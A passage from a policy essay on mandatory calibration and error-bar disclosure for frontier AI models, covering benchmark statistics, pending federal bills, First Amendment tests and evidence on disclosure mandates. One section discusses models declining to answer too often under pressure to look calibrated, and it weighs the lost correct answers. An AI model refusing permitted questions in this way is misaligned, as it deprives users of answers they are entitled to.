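where $a_i$ is the model's ability, $d_j$ is the question's difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the chance of a correct answer is 73%. If it falls short by 1, the chance is 27%.

The evaluator fits this formula to the replies of several models at once. A question that almost every model gets wrong receives a high difficulty, and the spread of the difficulties gives $\sigma$. The evaluator can then average a model's chance of success over the bell curve to estimate its accuracy on the wider pool. A larger $\sigma$ means the choice of questions matters more, so the error bar for the wider pool must be larger.

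A simplified example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a benchmark has 100 independent questions, and a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half and a 50% chance for each question in the other. Its average accuracy is 70%. The two error bars with repeated runs are as follows.

| Runs of each question | Error bar for these 100 questions | Error bar for similar questions in general |
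|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 8.1 points | ± 9.0 points |
| 10 | ± 2.6 points | ± 4.7 points |
| 100 | ± 0.8 points | ± 4.0 points |

More runs can shrink the first error bar almost to nothing, but the second cannot fall below about 3.9 points without more questions. If a developer reported "70% ± 0.8", that would be correct for the first quantity but badly misleading for the second.

The mixed model relies on more assumptions than the simple formula. It assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve, which may not be true if a test combines easy recall questions with a few very hard problems. Questions that are hard for most AI models may also be easy for one that saw the answers in training. A rule requiring the mixed model would therefore need to require developers to check how well it fits the data.

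No law requires companies to use either document. A California developer could make the guidance binding on itself by promising in its safety framework to follow it. Even then, two reports would be hard to compare if the companies ran different tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a critique of a blueprint for a federal framework, argues more broadly that comparable transparency reports and outside audits depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Such methods are missing for many weapons and loss-of-control tests, but statistical methods for putting error bars on benchmark scores have existed for decades.

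### Three federal proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI pending, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. The table's last column is an interpretation of where a rule on uncertainty could fit.

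| Proposal | Stage | Who would evaluate models | Possible place for a rule on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Original version introduced in July, since revised | Independent verification organisations | Criteria for licensing those organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for approving a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft released on 2 December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards |

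Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, praised it for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute because best practices change. Under the July version, the Commerce Department would have set the criteria for licensing verifiers. It could have required them to recalculate error bars from question-by-question results, or ignored the subject.

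The July bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Rep. Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, welcomed the resulting uniformity in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Trahan's revised version and the other two proposals would not override stronger state laws, so a state could add a calibration requirement even if Congress passed one of them. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, which contains no binding federal safety standards.

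Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act as part of a package on AI safety, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Requiring approval would give a regulator more leverage than requiring publication, because the regulator could refuse to consider an application whose results lacked sample sizes or uncertainty intervals, much as FDA reviewers can ask a device maker for missing data.

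Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and later released draft text, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency among the bill's aims, but not calibration. Evaluators inside a company could calculate error bars themselves, so they would depend less on what the company chose to report.

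One of the draft's more ambitious provisions would let CAISI require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Statistical error would affect its enforcement. For example, a company might be limited to a gain of 5 points per version on a certain test. If its old model scores 60% and its new one 66%, each on a separate set of 500 questions, the 95% interval for the gain runs from almost zero to 12 points, so the test cannot establish whether the company broke the limit. CAISI would have to require larger tests or decide in advance whether to judge companies by the measured gain or by one end of its interval.

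Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Trump administration is already reviewing models before release. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published the framework it used for these reviews, so the public could not tell whether developers had to submit error bars. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

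### Could a compelled calibration figure survive in court?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies publish information, as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most lenient toward disclosure rules that meet the test in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to include that information. Under the test, a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

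If *Zauderer* does not apply, the government faces a harder test. For other commercial speech, it usually has to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. For most compelled speech outside commerce, the rule must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. Strict scrutiny requires the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the main warning for a disclosure law. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny and held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that the reports were not commercial speech and that they forced companies to express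 opinions on contentious subjects.

A California law requires a disclosure closer to AI model reports. Under the law, developers of generative AI must post a summary of their training data. xAI sued at the end of 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and forced it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued. That helps defenders of disclosure laws, but it is not a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

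A state defending a calibration rule would argue that the rule requires developers to report a measurement of their product. If a model attached 90% confidence to 1,000 answers on a named test and got 700 right, the 20-point gap would be a fact, regardless of the developer's opinion. Carmakers similarly have to display fuel economy figures from a prescribed test, even though actual driving differs from the test. The state could also cite *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit let a city require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on exposure to radio waves. The court accepted that *Zauderer* can cover disclosure requirements that serve purposes other than preventing deception.

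A developer would reply that the figure depends on disputed choices. Epstein and colleagues obtained two kinds of range from GPT-4o-mini on the same questions, and their coverage rates differed by 26 percentage points, so a state's choice of method would affect how bad the model looked. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, partly because most regulators disagreed with the assessment behind it. The developer could add that a system card is a free safety document, not an advertisement, and that the rule would force the developer to run a test it considers misleading.

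The state would probably have the better argument if the rule specified the questions, the method and the model settings, and let the developer add its own explanation. "On this test, answers with 90% confidence were right 70% of the time" is much harder to dispute than "this model is overconfident." A single official grade without that context would be easier to challenge, since it would judge the whole product by one contested method. The state would also need evidence that users rely on the confidence that models express, and the burden on developers would have to be modest.

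A required error bar is easier to defend because it qualifies a score the developer has already published, much as the information about court costs qualified the Ohio lawyer's promise. Requiring a developer to state the probability that its model will cause a catastrophe would be the hardest to defend, because that number would be the company's opinion on a question experts dispute, similar to the reports in *X Corp.* SB 53 avoids much of this problem by letting developers summarise their assessments in their own words.

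## Arguments for and against a mandatory disclosure

Even if a calibration rule survived in court, it would have to do enough good to justify its burden. Few people have directly addressed whether it would. Researchers who want developers to report calibration have asked for professional norms, while supporters of disclosure laws have asked for test results in general. Many of the arguments for and against a calibration mandate therefore come from the wider debate about disclosure.

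### Who wants what

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It recommends reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result, preferably through community standards. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to at least resume publishing calibration curves like those OpenAI published for GPT-4. It states that no major release since GPT-4 has evaluated calibration, but this overlooks Meta's figures for Muse Spark 1.1.

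*The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) proposes a legal duty to publish system cards that would apply only to the largest developers. *AI Transparency Hidden Design Choices and the Case for Disclosure* (America First Policy Institute, 2026) calls on policymakers to require developers to publish evaluation results. Rep. Don Beyer's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure requirements, which would cover a model's limitations and how its developer evaluates it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Beyer argues that the bill would help users decide whether to trust a model, which is also the main purpose of a calibration figure.

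### Deciding which answers to check

A company that uses a model to answer customers has to decide which answers a person should check. Suppose it accepts 10,000 answers unchecked because the model stated 95% confidence in each. About 500 of them are wrong if the model is calibrated, but about 2,000 are wrong if its true accuracy on such answers is 80%.

The difference can reverse the company's decision. Let a check cost $c$ and an error that reaches a customer cost $C$. If answers are right with probability $p$, and a check always catches an error, checking pays when

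$$(1-p)\,C > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{C}.$$

With invented costs of $5 per check and $50 per error, checking pays below an accuracy of 90%.

| True accuracy | Errors in 10,000 answers | Cost of accepting all | Cost of checking all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 80% | 2,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

If a model's stated confidence was 95% but its answers were right only 80% of the time, a company that relied on the stated figure would skip the checks and lose $50,000 more than it had to. Hu and colleagues want model providers to establish how reliable their models' confidence signals are, and the companies that build on those models to decide how to use the signals. End users don't need to see a number, because low confidence can trigger a search, a clarifying question or a human review.

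A large customer can discover the problem without the developer's help. Checking a random 200 of the 10,000 answers would cost $1,000 and should find about 10 errors if the model is 95% accurate, or about 40 if it is 80% accurate. A published figure matters more to customers who are still choosing a model, who ask too few questions to run such a test, or who learn only months later whether an answer was right.

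The customer would also need to know how the developer asked the model for its confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the request without changing its meaning can change the stated confidence in the same answer enough to alter a decision based on a threshold. A developer would have to publish its wording along with its results.

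### What developers choose to publish

In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration objected to unstandardised model cards. Because each developer decides what to include, readers cannot compare models or tell whether a company left something out because it did not know or did not want to say.

Developers that can choose which test to report can also pick the most flattering result. Suppose a model is overconfident by 10 points on each of five tests, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. A developer that published only the lowest of the five results would report overconfidence of about 6.5 points on average, without falsifying any number. A rule that named the test in advance would remove this advantage.

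Companies can also stop publishing. The average score on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell almost to its 2023 level of 37 after rising in 2024. In 2024 the index team had asked companies for reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The 2025 fall partly reflects stricter indicators, but some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI published a calibration plot for GPT-4 but included none in the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 cards. Anthropic argues that a legal duty would prevent companies from withdrawing disclosures as models become more powerful.

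### Training incentives and the price of an error bar

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers train for what they measure, and that calibration suffers because they rarely measure it. Hu and colleagues similarly want curves published so that the damage from post-training is visible. Neither paper tests whether publication would change training. The calibration error of Meta's Muse Spark more than halved between two versions, but there is no evidence that publishing the figure caused the fall.

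Error bars need even less new work. A developer that has stored its question-by-question results can calculate them without rerunning the model, although it must also record which questions belong together. For calibration, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong. The developer only has to add a confidence score. None of these advocates estimates the financial cost, and the calculations may be the smaller part of it, because lawyers will also want to check the figures once the law punishes errors in a report.

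### Will a metric fixed in law go out of date?

Anthropic supports a duty to publish system cards but opposes rigid government standards, arguing that evaluation methods become outdated within months. Test questions do become outdated that quickly, as the rapid rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam shows.

Calibration statistics last longer than the test questions. The Brier score dates from 1950 and works as well for a language model as for a rain forecast. A legislature could require a proper scoring rule and a reliability diagram, and let an agency replace the questions. Beyer's bill would delegate the details in this way. Congress did something similar when it required carmakers to disclose rollover risk and required the ratings to become more accurate over time.

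Lawmakers could also let developers choose the metric but require them to describe the test. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, proposes a card that would contain the test protocol and uncertainty intervals without prescribing one definition of fairness. The American model cards for hospital software showed the drawback of this approach, because each developer could choose its own measure of validity. Buyers need at least one figure that every developer calculates the same way.

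### Averages and false assurance

A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in the field a customer cares about. For example, a model might state 90% confidence in every answer on a test where four-fifths of the questions are on general subjects and one-fifth are on law. If it gets 95% of the general questions and 70% of the legal questions right, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. A law firm that accepted 10,000 of its legal answers would expect 1,000 errors and get 3,000.

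*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that displayed confidence can falsely reassure users when the test questions differ from the questions users ask. It recommends using confidence to decide what to verify rather than treating it as a guarantee. A disclosure rule could reduce this risk by requiring developers to report results by subject.

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) describes a framework that has been applied to AI tools in criminal justice. The team that deploys a system sets a minimum score for each aspect of quality, so a good average cannot make up for a failing score on one aspect. The team also compares an automated judge's scores with those of human experts, and people keep checking where the two differ.

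If the figure were withheld, users would still judge an answer's reliability by its tone. Hu and colleagues cite research in which people consistently overestimated a model's accuracy when they could not see its internal uncertainty. An imperfect calibration figure with a clear description of the test is probably better than tone alone, though a single official grade might not be.

### Do people ignore mandated disclosures?

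The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think disclosure mandates have failed almost everywhere. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* and a later book, they surveyed rules on loans, medical consent and contracts. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, their 2015 essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that mandates fail mainly because people do not read complex information about subjects they do not understand, and because each new disclosure competes with all the others for their attention. Regulators designed a better mortgage form that did well in experiments, but a borrower receives at least 50 forms at closing. A calibration table on page 140 of a system card would have the same problem.

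Another scholar replied in The Regulatory Review that disclosure can work even if buyers ignore it, because sellers have to measure the problem and do not want to look bad. Large American water utilities reduced their total violations by 30 to 44% after they were required to report contaminants, although customers could hardly switch supplier. Medicare's published ratings of dialysis centres did not change how many patients the centres attracted, but death rates fell at centres with poor ratings. Some of that fall could be chance, because a centre that has an unusually bad period will often do better in the next one.

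The most famous success of disclosure, restaurant hygiene grading, is now in dispute. Los Angeles County introduced grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced the result, then extended the hospital data from five years to more than 25. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994, after a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California. The original method also showed the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

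In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but acknowledged that admissions in Los Angeles had not fallen significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved restaurants nearby. That could explain why the whole region improved after 1998, but not why admissions began to fall four years earlier. The evidence that grades prevented illness is therefore weak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the original study's other findings, that inspection scores rose and customers responded to the grades.

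The grades were also unreliable. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious flaws in how grading worked. In New York, inspectors differed too much for a grade to be dependable. A calibration score from a small test would have a similar weakness, since a developer could move up or down a ranking by chance.

The evidence on food labels is better. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* combined 60 studies and found that labels reduced people's energy intake by 6.6%. Manufacturers also cut artificial trans fat in their products by 64% (95% interval 38% to 91%) and sodium by 9% (0.6% to 17%), although these averages come from only three and four estimates, respectively. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between voluntary and legally required labels, but it had so few estimates on manufacturers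 that it could easily have missed one.

The form of the label seems to matter. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reviewed 26 articles on whether manufacturers changed their recipes. Two covered labels that gave only numbers, and neither found an effect. Nearly all the articles on labels that interpreted the numbers, such as traffic lights, did find an effect. But interpretive labels don't always work, and a menu study cited in *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants* found that the number of very salty dishes had not fallen about a year after the city made chain restaurants mark them with a warning icon.

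An expected calibration error of 0.074 is harder to understand than a statement such as "70% of the answers the model gave with 90% confidence were correct."

### A disclosure law that few employers visibly followed

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual audit of how the tools affect people of different races and genders. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

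Nobody could tell how many of the employers without a published audit had broken the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might have withheld a bad result. By the usual rule of thumb, a result below 0.8 is grounds for suspecting discrimination. Nearly all the published audits had results above that level, as one would expect if employers with worse results tended not to publish.

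New York City relied on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, and applicants could rarely know whether they had grounds to complain. The state comptroller later audited the enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

A frontier model rule could avoid part of this failure by using a trigger that outsiders can check, such as a model's release by a company above a revenue threshold. The rule would still need to address the fear of lawsuits. *Null Compliance* points out that an employer's audit could serve as evidence in a discrimination case, so staying silent may cost the employer less than complying. A developer might likewise worry that a poor calibration figure would be used against it in a lawsuit over a harmful answer. Lawmakers could reassure developers by specifying that an honest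 figure is not in itself proof of a defect.

### Small developers and open weights

In *AI Model Facts*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, Perault argues that heavy mandates would burden startups more than large companies. A large company can spread the cost of compliance over thousands of employees, while a startup may not have a general counsel and would have to follow different rules in different states. Perault expects such mandates to make the AI market more concentrated.

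Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California partly does with its $500 million threshold. Anthropic has suggested a threshold of around $100 million in annual revenue. Perault himself accepts a short mandatory fact sheet from developers of base models, which could include results on established, uncontroversial benchmarks that are cheap to run. The sheet could easily include error bars for those results. He would not ask startups that adapt someone else's open model to report on the original, but they could report benchmark results for their own version.

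Further training can change a model's calibration, and the original developer of an open-weight model cannot measure every modified copy. For these copies, a public fund for outside testing would probably achieve more than requiring developers to report calibration.

### The cost of saying "I don't know"

Pressure to look calibrated could make models decline to answer too often. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and declines them all, users avoid about 40 errors but lose about 60 correct answers. Avoiding the errors is worth that loss when the questions are about drug doses, but not when they are about crossword clues.

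Hu and colleagues consider the related objection that people often prefer confident, direct replies and find hedging evasive. They propose separating the confidence signal from what the user sees. The model can still answer at 60% confidence, and a calibration test gives it no credit for refusing. The application can then decide whether to show the answer, add a warning or ask a person.

Reporting hallucination rates puts pressure on developers to make their models abstain more often, so a rule should require them to publish abstention rates alongside hallucination rates. No one has tested whether users would tolerate the more cautious models that a disclosure rule might produce.

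### Could independent testers do it better?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that intermediaries, who interpret complex information and advise others, are a better alternative to mandated disclosure and do not depend on it. They have a point about calibration on short factual questions, because Scale Labs and Artificial Analysis already compare models on this without a disclosure law.

These testers can measure only what they have access to, though, and no one requires them to keep reporting calibration. The transparency index found that only some companies let outside evaluators assess their models before release. Testers can't recalculate the error bar on a developer's private weapons test without the results for each question, and they can't infer from the model's answers how unsure the company was about releasing it. Lawmakers could require developers to give testers access, which may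 be more useful than requiring them to publish more figures.

### Designs between nothing and a full mandate

| Design | Closest existing example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests | Experts can revise it quickly | Developers can ignore it |
| Duty to report or explain | The EU code's provision on missing outside evaluators | Omissions become visible | Explanations may turn into boilerplate |
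| Third-party testing | Scale Labs and Artificial Analysis | Every model gets the same questions | Testers need access and money |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The EU Model Report | It can include sensitive details | The public cannot check it |
| Duty on deployers | New York City's hiring law | The test can match the actual use | Deployers may lack skill and access |
| Full mandate with named metrics | The FDA's rule for retinal software | Results are comparable | The metrics may suit some products badly |

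A voluntary standard works best if readers take a missing disclosure as a sign of poor results, but they may have no good reason to do so. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades. Only 57.6% of inspections led to a grade being posted online, and 48% of the restaurants that did not post had earned an A, according to the reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review.

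Under a duty to report or explain, a developer that had not measured calibration would have to say so and give its reason. To prevent boilerplate, the rule could accept only a few reasons, such as a task with no agreed right answer. A central public register would also make the disclosures easier to find. New York City has none for its hiring audits, so the students had to search each employer's website. NTIA points to one model, the database where American companies file their financial reports.

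Requiring deployers to do the testing would put it closest to the people affected. But most employers in New York lease their hiring tools from vendors, and neither the employers nor their auditors usually have access to a tool's inner workings or training data. A deployer of a frontier model can at least check a sample of its answers, but would still depend on the developer to announce updates that could change the result.

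### A design for each kind of uncertainty

Reporting statistical error is well suited to a full mandate. A rule could require any developer that publishes a test score in a release document to give the number of questions, the number of runs, a 95% interval and the method of calculation. The usual objections are weak here because the methods are well established and the reporting takes little work. An agency should specify the method, because the method has to work when questions are related to each other or a score is zero. The rule could lead developers to publish fewer scores, so it would need to be paired with a duty to report the main risk tests.

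Developers should have to report how well calibrated their models' answers are, or explain why they have not. For at least one set of factual questions, a developer would publish a reliability diagram, the number of answers and the accuracy in each bin, and the exact prompt. Independent testers would compare models from different companies. No single metric is yet good enough to write into a statute, and an average on public questions predicts too little about a particular use to justify a pass mark. Where a wrong answer can injure someone or make them lose a job, the deployer should also have to test a sample of its own cases.

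Developers should report their uncertainty about risk in a confidential report to a regulator and in a shorter public account. The regulator can see the results of weapons-related tests, the disagreements among staff and the evidence that would change the conclusion. It can also ask about models that the company uses only internally, which may never have a public system card. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a list of information that could serve both public system cards and the private periodic reports that new laws require.

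The public account should give the rating, the main reasons for doubt and what would overturn the judgement, in words rather than numbers if the developer prefers. If the developer had to give a probability of catastrophe, nobody could check it, so the regulator could instead collect and score the developer's forecasts of smaller events.

Even a candid report would not stop a company from releasing a model it had serious doubts about. One critic of Ben-Shahar and Schneider, also writing in The Regulatory Review, calls disclosure a fig leaf for the failure to regulate. A regulator that reads about an unacceptable risk can delay or stop the release only if the law also gives it that power.
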